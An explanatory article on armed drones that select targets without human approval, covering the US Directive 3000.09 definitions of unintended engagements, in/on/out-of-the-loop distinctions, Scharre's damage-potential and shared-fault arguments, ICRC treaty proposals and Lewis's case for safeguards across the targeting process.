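# Drones without a human in the loop and the risk of unintended engagements

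## What an unintended engagement is and what it means to take the human out of the loop

An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not intend to target. The term comes from US military policy on autonomy in weapons, where an engagement means a single attack by a weapon on a target. Armed forces are now adopting drones that can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, which is often called taking the human "out of the loop." Critics argue that this will make unintended engagements more frequent or more harmful.

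Some 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because of operational risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government does not support a ban. In a 2018 white paper, it argued that automating target identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

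People also make targeting mistakes, so judging the risk of removing them from the loop means comparing their mistakes with a machine's. That comparison is difficult partly because most public knowledge of drone strikes comes from remotely piloted aircraft. A much-quoted finding is that US drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Those drones were remotely piloted, so the finding does not directly show what happens when software picks the target.

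### The US definition and the 2023 revision

The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an unintended engagement as "the use of force resulting in damage to persons or objects" other than those that human operators meant to target. The revised version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as "the use of force against persons or objects" other than those that commanders or operators meant to target. Both definitions also include collateral damage (harm to bystanders and their property) at levels beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

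Human Rights Watch objected to the change from "resulting in damage to" to "against." It reads the new definition as covering only force that hits the wrong target, and no longer every kind of unintended harm. On that reading, the definition would include a weapon that targeted a civilian but not one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society groups that the department had meant to broaden the term to include anything a weapon targets that it was not designed to target.

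The objection is weaker than it looks, because Human Rights Watch stops quoting both texts just before the clause on collateral damage. Under either version, excessive damage to a power station beside a valid target is an unintended engagement. The official also has a point about breadth, since only the 2023 wording covers a drone that dives at a school bus and misses, damaging nothing. But the revision removed a simple test. If a weapon goes astray and wrecks a house, the only question under the 2012 wording was whether the operators had meant to target the house. Read strictly, that test also counted every window broken next to a lawful target as an unintended engagement. Under the 2023 wording, someone has to decide whether the force was "against" the house and, if it was not, whether the damage was unacceptable.

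Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change." Two features of the glossary matter more for the dispute about autonomy. Its list of failures that can lead to unintended engagements starts with human error and also includes software faults, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, so the category is not limited to machine mistakes. The glossary also states the aim of reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but gives no figure for those levels.

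### Four kinds of unintended engagement

Misidentification means attacking civilians or friendly forces in the belief that they are enemy targets. It can happen even when the weapon works perfectly. For example, a crew might watch a car, conclude that it carries fighters, and destroy it, when the passengers are actually a family. The directive's wording fits this case awkwardly because the crew did intend to hit that car. The strike counts as unintended only if the intended target is defined by its kind (enemy fighters) rather than as that particular car. A fair comparison between people and software needs this definition, because otherwise the same mistaken strike would count as an unintended engagement only when software picked the car.

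Excessive harm around a valid target is a different failure, in which the weapon hits the right target but harms too many bystanders. Whether the harm is excessive depends on the law and on what the commander accepted beforehand. If a commander lawfully accepts that two bystanders may die, and two do, the strike is a civilian casualty incident but not an unintended engagement. Counts of civilian casualties and unintended engagements therefore overlap but measure different things.

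Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is often also a misidentification. It deserves a separate heading because the forces at risk can help prevent it, for instance by broadcasting their position, which civilians on a road usually cannot do. The directive does not name friendly fire, but its general wording covers it because no commander intends it.

The directive also does not mention attacks that start or widen a conflict. An attack belongs in this category because of its consequences. If a patrolling drone fired on a neighboring state's coast guard vessel, the attack might injure nobody, and so not appear in a casualty table, but still be the most serious mistake of the four.

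### In, on and out of the loop

Take a small armed drone that searches ten kilometers of road for enemy missile launchers, which are mounted on trucks.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends pictures to an operator. Software may mark a truck as a possible launcher, but the drone attacks only after the operator selects the truck. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Its definition also allows the operator to select a "specific target group," such as one column of launchers, so the operator need not approve each truck separately. A whole class of target, such as every launcher of a given model, does not qualify as a specific group.

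With a human on the loop, the software selects a truck and begins the attack while the operator watches. The operator might have ten seconds to cancel, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

With the human out of the loop, the drone flies along the same road with no radio link, or too fast for anyone to react. Software compares the camera image with a stored description of a launcher, and the drone attacks when the two match. People still choose the road, the hours and the description, but the software selects the truck, and they may not learn which one the drone attacked.

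Sources define these labels differently. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's "autonomous weapon system" with the human out of the loop and contrasts it with weapons that a person supervises. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, because they can select and attack targets without further input. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, classifies on-the-loop systems as "semi-autonomous." Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories.

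*Warfare* also notes that the difference between having a human on the loop and out of the loop is one of degree. A commander who switches on a sentry gun can switch it off again, which looks like supervision. But the gun detects and fires so much faster than a person can follow that the switch may be of little use. Similarly, the ten seconds in the truck example allow supervision only if a person has time to notice the wrong truck, recognize the mistake and cancel.

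US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which then operates by itself. The policy also requires testing and senior review of many autonomous weapons.

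### What people contribute to the targeting process

The targeting process is the series of steps from finding a possible target to judging the result of the strike. When a crew flies the drone remotely, people have work to do at every step.

Analysts and crew decide where to look, and the sensors find a truck. To identify it, they consider its shape, where it came from, any relevant intelligence reports, and whether its movements make sense for a launcher. They then keep watching, which can reveal that the driver is delivering bread or that children play near where the truck parks, and gives them time to notice an early mistake. Before a strike, staff estimate the harm to bystanders. A Department of Defense instruction sets out a method for estimating collateral damage and rules for managing no-strike entities, the sites and objects that forces must not attack. Someone with the authority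 to approve the strike then weighs the estimate against the value of the target and approves or refuses it.

Before the crew releases the weapon, they can hold fire if a bus pulls up. With some guided weapons, they can still abort after release by steering the weapon away. Finally, people assess what they hit. If they don't discover an error at this stage, they won't correct for it in the next strike.

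An autonomous drone moves much of this work to before launch. Planners can study the road, consult the no-strike list and estimate the likely harm, but only for a stretch of ground over several hours, without knowing which truck the drone will attack or who will be standing next to it. A single match between an image and a stored description then replaces identification, approval and release. Watching may disappear altogether. To limit the damage from errors, the directive requires a weapon to break off or ask an operator for more input if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. That safeguard does not prevent an attack on the wrong truck within that time and area.

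Software can also take over early steps while the weapon itself stays under human control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, describe decision support systems that recommend targets to commanders. People decide whether to proceed, and operators then use weapons that may or may not be autonomous. Horowitz and Kahn maintain that the recommending software is not a weapon system. An error in its recommendation can still lead to a strike on the wrong target.

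### Remotely piloted drones and drones that lose their link

Whether a drone's crew is on board is a separate question from whether a person selects its targets. The crew of a remotely piloted drone controls it from elsewhere and decides when it fires. In an autonomous weapon, software selects the target. An aircraft can fly its whole route by itself and still need a person to approve the attack, and in principle a remotely piloted aircraft could release a missile that selects its own target. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, so some strikes by remotely piloted drones use weapons it does not cover.

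Jamming has led to drones that a human controls for only part of an attack. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes "last-mile autonomy," which Russia and Ukraine both use routinely. An operator finds and designates a target, then software steers the drone through the final seconds, keeping its lock even after jamming cuts the radio link. In tests that Ukraine's defense ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

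Under the US definitions this drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. That person was in the loop to approve the attack, but once the link is lost they can't abort it and are in that sense out of the loop. At 100 kilometers an hour a drone covers 500 meters in 18 seconds, which is little time for the scene to change but enough for a car to pull alongside the target. The longer the drone flies after losing contact, the less reliable the operator's original judgment becomes.

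Older weapons raise the same problem. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz described missiles that fly some distance, switch on a seeker and home in on a radar, with no human supervision after launch. The radar could be on the roof of a school. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

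The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, on July 6, 2026 had no human in the loop. Its operators sent it toward a petrol station without a radio link and without designating a target. According to a New York Times investigation summarized by the Hindustan Times, software chose what to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building, killing three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The deaths seem to have resulted from the miss, not from the software mistaking people for tanks. A piloted drone can also miss, although a pilot might have seen people sheltering there and turned away. Investigators could tell how the drone had worked only because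 its computer was unencrypted, since a drone with last-mile autonomy can look identical from the outside.

### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

The definitions became a public issue through a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the rupture to vocabulary, because Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" are different categories.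 The Pentagon's category includes guns such as the Phalanx, in service since the 1980s, which defends ships against missiles and can fire by algorithm.

One proposal is to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and treats the kill chain, the linked steps from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require rewriting the definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing terms.

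Suppose software sifts a day of imagery and lists forty trucks as launchers, an officer approves all forty within an hour, and ordinary guided missiles destroy them. Under the directive's definition, no autonomous weapon took part. But if the list was wrong, the people in the trucks died just as they would have if an autonomous weapon had struck them. That is a good reason to examine the whole process when asking how unintended engagements arise, but a weaker reason to call the whole process an autonomous weapon, because the term would then no longer separate strikes where a person selected the target from strikes where nobody did.

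Official statements have not cleared this up. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon, in its April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx unless "AI" excludes older algorithms. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, was more direct. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that he could foresee AI determining what to hit, provided people were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended.

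The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by early September) and yearly reviews after that. It does not prescribe new definitions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes two proposals in Congress, a Senate draft that would regulate autonomous weapons in some detail and a sparer House bill that leaves more to the Pentagon's update.

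The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public. In mid-October, weeks after the deadline, Horowitz and Kahn were still linking to the existing directive for the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it, since the law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days but sets no deadline for telling the public.

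## The case that removing human approval raises the risk

The main safety argument for keeping a person in the loop is that when an autonomous weapon fails, it can do far more damage before anyone stops it than a weapon under human control. Paul Scharre made this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) while at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often, so the argument does not depend on people being more accurate than software.

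Scharre leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that the weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions. He calls this assumption contestable, but thought it already held in a few settings, such as under the sea or against military vehicles, provided no civilians were around and the weapon was tightly limited in time and area. His argument is about the rare failures of a weapon that normally works, so it is hard to rebut just by pointing to better software. It applies less to a drone hunting for people in a city, where the assumption may not hold.

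### What sets the damage potential

Scharre counts any behavior that departs from the operator's intentions as a failure. The risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequences, which grow with the time between the failure and its correction. He calls the harm a weapon could do in that time its damage potential.

People can correct a malfunctioning weapon soonest when they approve each attack, because the weapon stops after every one. A supervisor first has to notice the problem and work out what is wrong. With the human out of the loop, nobody can correct the weapon until the mission ends. Scharre compares this to a household thermostat whose owner is away and learns of a failure only on coming home.

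Several other things affect damage potential. A 2,000-pound bomb does more harm than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. A weapon that attacks quickly can make several mistakes before an operator reacts. Its ammunition limits how many mistakes it can make, and its range and endurance determine how many wrong targets it might come across. Identical weapons probably share any software flaw, so Scharre says a military also has to add up the damage potential of every copy in use at one time.

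Suppose a failing drone carries four missiles and attacks a wrong target every ten minutes. An operator who stops it 15 minutes after the first attack limits it to two wrong strikes. If nobody can contact the drone, it fires all four missiles within half an hour. The number of wrong strikes then depends on how much ammunition it carries, not on how long it can stay in the air.

Human approval does not guarantee that the first strike is right. Scharre accepts that an operator may notice a failure only after it has done harm. He sees approval as useful because the weapon can't make a second mistake unless a person approves another strike. But this only helps if someone discovers the first strike was wrong. A crew that destroys a civilian radar and records it as an enemy one has no reason to refuse the next target.

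### The same fault in four anti-radar weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars to show how much a weapon's design matters. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is a US missile that homes in on radar signals and flies for about four and a half minutes. Before firing it at a known or likely radar, the operator can consider the radar's surroundings, such as whether it is in a town. The fault causes harm only if a wrong object is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is on. After one bad hit, the operator can stop firing HARMs.

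The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that searches for a target and dives into it. It can fly for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a rough idea of where enemy radars are. The same fault is more dangerous in a Harpy because it searches a larger area for longer, which gives it more chances to find a wrong object. Each Harpy can hit only one object, and the operators can hold back any they haven't launched, but they may be unable to recall those already flying.

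The third weapon is a hypothetical drone that searches as widely as a Harpy but needs human approval to attack. When it finds what looks like a radar, it sends data to its controllers, perhaps including an image of the target and its surroundings. If they approve, it launches a missile similar to a HARM. The fault would produce bad suggestions over a wide area, but a person would have to approve each one before the drone attacked.

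Without the approval step, the same drone could attack one wrong object after another until it ran out of missiles. Depending on its design, it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles.

The two drones are a better test of human approval than the HARM and the Harpy, because the drones differ only in whether a person approves each target. A person launches both the HARM and the Harpy, which differ mainly in how far and how long they search. If each drone carries six missiles, one fault could lead the autonomous drone to make six wrong strikes. The other drone could make six only if its controllers approved a wrong target six times, so how much safer it is depends on how well people catch the machine's errors.

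Scharre also points out that a drone can return to base, so commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis. They would not do this with a Harpy, since launching one amounts to a decision to use force. An autonomous drone on patrol might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when its operators wanted no attack, which could lead to war.

### A fault that every copy shares

Copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Two human crews looking at the same truck may reach different conclusions, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake simultaneously. He describes how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the crossing would affect the software, although the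 crossing itself was easy to foresee.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a military has 200 crews flying armed drones remotely. Each crew has a 0.004 probability of making one wrong strike on a given day, and the crews err independently. Together they would average 200 × 0.004, or 0.8, wrong strikes a day.

Now suppose the military replaces them with 200 autonomous drones that carry four missiles each. The drones make no ordinary mistakes, but they share one software fault. Each day there is a 0.001 probability that a rare condition triggers the fault, which makes every drone fire all its missiles at wrong targets. That event would cause 800 wrong strikes, so the average is again 0.001 × 800 = 0.8 a day.

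| | 200 crews, independent errors | 200 autonomous drones, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong strikes per day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Days without a wrong strike | 45% | 99.9% |
| Wrong strikes on a bad day | Usually one or two; five or more about once in two years | 800 |
| Average wrong strikes per year | 292 | 292 |
| Chance of a year without a wrong strike | Practically zero | 69% |

After one year, the crews would probably have made almost 300 wrong strikes, while the drones would most likely have made none. Anyone comparing the two records would conclude that the drones were much safer, and the military would have to wait 1,000 days, on average, to find out otherwise.

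The two forces also do different kinds of harm. When crews make scattered mistakes, investigators can study each one and commanders can change the training or the rules before many more happen. Eight hundred wrong strikes in a day could destroy an allied brigade or bring a neutral country into the war before anyone could learn from the first few. Still, someone who cares only about the long-run number of wrong strikes should be indifferent between the two forces. The case for the crews depends on 800 wrong strikes at once being worse than 800 spread over years, which seems right for friendly fire and escalation but is less obvious for civilians killed in separate villages.

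The result depends heavily on all 200 drones meeting the triggering condition together. If they instead flew in 20 groups of ten over different terrain, and each group independently had a 0.001 probability of triggering the fault each day, the average would stay at 0.8 wrong strikes a day, but the typical disaster would shrink to 40 wrong strikes and happen about every 50 days. The original example also assumes that nobody can stop the drones. If operators could halt the whole fleet after 20 wrong strikes, the average would fall to 0.02 a day, one-fortieth of the crews' figure. This supports Scharre's emphasis on the time to correction, but it also suggests that a reliable way to halt the fleet could provide much of the protection that approving each strike does.

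Treating the crews as independent is also a simplification, because they rely on the same intelligence reports, maps and training. If headquarters gave all of them the same wrong description of an enemy truck, their mistakes would also come in clusters. If they were approving targets that one program had picked, they would repeat its mistakes except the ones they caught.

In war, an enemy who discovered the fault could trigger it deliberately, when it would do the most harm. According to Scharre, the enemy could do this by hacking the weapon, sending false data to its sensors, or using tricks that exploit its predictable behavior.

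Even without an enemy, the probability of the drones' shared fault may be hard to know. In the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the true probability of the fault were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the drones would average eight wrong strikes a day, ten times as many as the crews. Records of remotely piloted strikes could help a military estimate the crews' error rate, but they contain no information about the shared fault.

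### Normal accidents

Scharre believes that militaries can make such failures rarer but cannot rule them out. He bases this on normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed in a 1984 book on hazardous technologies. The theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others too quickly for people to respond. Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them.

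His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

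Scharre sees the same pattern in the US Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the software misclassified a British jet as a missile, the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. In the second, the system displayed a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realizing that it was in automatic mode and would fire.

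Scharre argues that the operators at least kept these errors from multiplying, and that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible because 60 batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. But the army's decision to put its batteries on standby after the first loss only partly worked, since the second loss came little more than a week later and happened in a different way. The case shows how automated weapons and their operators can fail together, but because the Patriot is a ground-based missile system, it can't be used to estimate how often an autonomous drone would fail.

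In Perrow's terms, human approval loosens the coupling. Scharre compares it to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, because it puts a pause between engagements. However, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that backups sometimes cause accidents by making a system more complicated, and that a person added as a backup may not understand what the machine is doing in time to help. It concludes that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Normal accident theory therefore supports having a pause more strongly than it supports having a person approve each engagement.

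A rival theory, high reliability theory, holds that well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology very safely. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety program called SUBSAFE, and in the next 40 years it lost only one, which the program had not certified. Scharre accepts this record but thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply the same standards to every autonomous weapon across many units and countries. UNIDIR adds that a careful culture among operators may not be enough when the weapon works largely outside their control.

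The submarine record does show that calling an accident "inevitable" conveys little. Normal accident theory does not predict whether the next accident will come in a month or in a century, and a military needs a rough idea of which before it decides whether to buy a weapon.

### Does the theory apply to a small drone?

Perrow's examples are large installations, and the most dangerous weapon Scharre describes is a big aircraft with several missiles. Many drones now in use are much smaller.

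The theory partly fits a quadcopter that carries one warhead and searches for armored vehicles on its own, using a camera and recognition software. The hardware is simple, but the software may be a trained neural network whose workings even the operators do not fully understand. The coupling is tight in the last few seconds before it strikes, when nobody has time to correct an error.

A failure in the quadcopter has no way to spread. If the software mistakes a bus for an armored vehicle, the drone hits the bus and the accident is over. One part made one error, of a kind designers can foresee. The damage potential is also low, because the drone has one warhead and usually a short flight. The passengers are still harmed, but a crew who made the same mistake with the same warhead would have done them the same harm. A drone with last-mile autonomy is safer still in this respect, because an operator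 has already chosen its target. Like the HARM, it has very little time or space to find something else to hit.

The theory fits the force that launches the drones better than the individual drone. Soldiers who send out 500 drones one at a time and check what each one hits have plenty of slack. But if they launch all 500 at once, without radio links and with the same software update, one flaw could send all of them to the wrong targets before anyone knew. Drones that share data in flight would be even more tightly coupled, because one drone's error could mislead the others.

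Even a simple system can make many mistakes if it is used often enough. Scharre imagines telling policymakers that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces, which they might reasonably consider safe. But a Pentagon advisory board estimated that the Patriot batteries in Iraq had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. At that rate, every million encounters would produce 100 attacks on friendly forces. Cheap drones are likely to be numerous, so the number of encounters may matter more for them than the complexity described by normal accident theory.

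### From the risk to limits and bans

Scharre recommends keeping a person in the loop wherever communications allow it, and says the military need for an autonomous weapon must be very strong to justify accepting its occasional failures. He also wants countries to agree on common "rules of the road," but he does not call for a ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has a similar concern but wants a binding treaty. Scharre treats uncertainty about what a weapon will do as a risk to weigh against its military value, but the ICRC holds that this uncertainty can also make the weapon unlawful.

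The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law requires people to judge whether a target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions they can take. Since the users of an autonomous weapon do not know what it will strike, they have to make these judgments beforehand, for every strike it might carry out anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The paper argues that this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

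The ICRC proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. A civilian truck can also become a lawful target if fighters use it, but recognizing this takes an understanding of the situation that a stored description can't provide. The ICRC would also limit how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of engagements it can carry out, and would allow it only where no civilians are present. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible. Otherwise, it must be able to destroy or disable itself.

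These limits cover most of the factors that Scharre says determine damage potential, including range, endurance, ammunition, type of target and time to correction. The ICRC (2019) had already argued that an autonomous weapon's effects become less predictable as its freedom of action in time and space increases. But the proposal does not clearly address the number of identical weapons in use. The ICRC wants to limit the "scale of use," and its example is the number of engagements a weapon can undertake. Five hundred drones with one warhead each could all stay within such a limit and still share a fault.

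Beyond these restrictions, the ICRC wants to prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons. One is weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC says is likely to include those using machine learning. Its reasoning is most convincing for software that keeps learning after launch, because the user cannot know how it will behave. Recognition software that is trained in advance and then left unchanged may still be opaque, but testers can measure how often it fails. The ban would affect few AI-guided drones that select their own targets if such measurements count as prediction, but it could affect most of them if users must also be able to explain each result.

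The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change in moments, for instance when a fighter surrenders or is wounded, and that such weapons are ethically unacceptable. Damage potential is not the main reason for the prohibition, since a small drone that attacks one person can do far less damage than an aircraft full of anti-radar missiles.

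Manufacturers have shown plenty of interest in drones that attack people, although Scharre doubted in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons of this kind would have much military use. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 loitering munitions. Fourteen were designed to be able to target people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The models for use against people could fly for 15 minutes to six hours. Most manufacturers said that a person had to authorize each attack, but some designs appeared to include an unused ability to attack without that authorization.

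Campaigners ask for much the same treaty as the ICRC but give more reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns of indiscriminate attacks, unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. These proposals would not ban every weapon that selects its own targets. Cordula Droege of the ICRC likewise said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim was "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems."

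UNIDIR raised a more sweeping option in 2016, though it thought the prospects were dim. States could prohibit or suspend autonomous weapons as a precaution and require those who want them to prove they are safe. It would be very hard to prove the absence of rare shared faults. The hypothetical fleet of 200 drones would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 days of trials without an incident, even though it still had the fault.

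States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. They gave themselves two more years to work out an agreement on autonomous weapons, but did not promise that it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, and that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a treaty. Activists quoted in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

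## The case that other safeguards can replace human approval of each strike

Larry Lewis, who spent years analyzing US combat operations, thinks much of the international debate about autonomous weapons focuses too narrowly on the moment when a weapon fires. In a 2018 report for CNA, a nonprofit research organization that advises the US government, he argues that people often make mistakes at that moment, and that US forces did better when they improved the steps before it. He wants negotiators to focus on reducing what he calls inadvertent engagements, and to treat control over the trigger as only one way to do that.

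### Mistakes made with a person deciding

Lewis found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. It was as common a cause as being near a valid target, which people often assume is why civilians die in airstrikes and firefights.

One of his examples took place in Kunar Province on May 15, 2011. US soldiers at a mountain observation post saw people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks, perhaps to improve a fighting position. The enemy had attacked every day for the past week, and the soldiers expected another attack. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them all for men. One person seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defense, which killed one girl and wounded four other young people. The victims, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting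 grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

Soldiers also misidentify each other. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent. That percentage depends heavily on one incident near Nasiriyah, where an A-10 attack aircraft killed at least ten Marines after controllers said no friendly forces were in the area. One of Lewis's examples is a Patriot battery that fired automatically, so a person did not make the final decision every time.

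These figures show that human approval lets many mistakes through, but not how often people make them. They are shares of the harm done, so they leave out strikes that went right or were called off. Lewis's figures are therefore compatible with software either reducing or increasing the harm from misidentification. If software halved that harm in Afghanistan and changed nothing else, civilian casualties would fall by about a quarter, and if it doubled the harm, they would rise by half.

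They also provide little evidence about drones. Of the six incidents he describes in detail, only the 2010 strike in Uruzgan involved a drone, and helicopters fired the missiles in that strike.

### Moving decisions earlier

In 2005, 2007 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan introduced new rules to protect civilians, with little success. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, then changed how units planned and trained, as well as the rules.

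Before an operation, planners began to look for risks to civilians and prepare alternatives. If they put snipers in good positions beforehand, for example, a unit that came under fire would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff also studied the "pattern of life" in an area (what people there normally did) so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat.

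Civilian casualties caused by the international force fell over time. Lewis thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. He reports no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the force's own casualties. However, he gives no figures for the decline, and since guidance, training and tactics all changed together, it is hard to tell how much each helped. He acknowledges that mistakes continued; the Kunar attack came two years after the changes began.

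This experience supports adding safeguards before the final decision more than it supports removing the person who makes it. Soldiers in Afghanistan still decided whether to fire, and the earlier safeguards gave them better information and more options. With an autonomous weapon, those safeguards have to prevent the mistake by themselves. Planners who knew that girls cut grass on a certain ridge in the morning could keep a drone away until noon. If the girls went in the afternoon one day, that restriction would not protect them, but a soldier who knew about the grass cutting might still recognize what they were doing.

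### The safety net and the test of error rates

Lewis calls his proposal a safety net of several safeguards, none of which is sufficient alone. One is good targeting practice, such as waiting when time allows, checking for civilians nobody has noticed, and asking whether the target might be something else. Another is government policy on buying and using autonomous weapons, in addition to the legal reviews that states must already carry out. He also wants new testing methods, because existing ones do not suit systems that change as they learn.

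The remaining safeguard is the choice of setting. Lewis suggests first using autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognize, such as underwater or in air defense, and against targets such as missiles and armored vehicles. Militaries would move to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones.

He sees compliance with the law of war as a minimum. To explain why, he cites a 2015 study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, which found that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although the other driver was at fault every time. The cars obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate drivers who broke them. A drone that followed every legal rule could similarly harm civilians whom a more cautious design would have spared. Lewis's finding that remotely piloted drones in Afghanistan caused civilian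 casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft also convinced him that precise weapons do not make up for a poor targeting process.

Lewis writes that human judgment "remains essential for autonomous weapons," but he would spread it across the whole targeting process instead of requiring a person to approve each strike.

He also proposes settling part of the dispute by comparing how often autonomous and other weapons cause unintended engagements. If autonomous weapons did so less often, he argues, the law might even oblige states to use them, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing their weapons.

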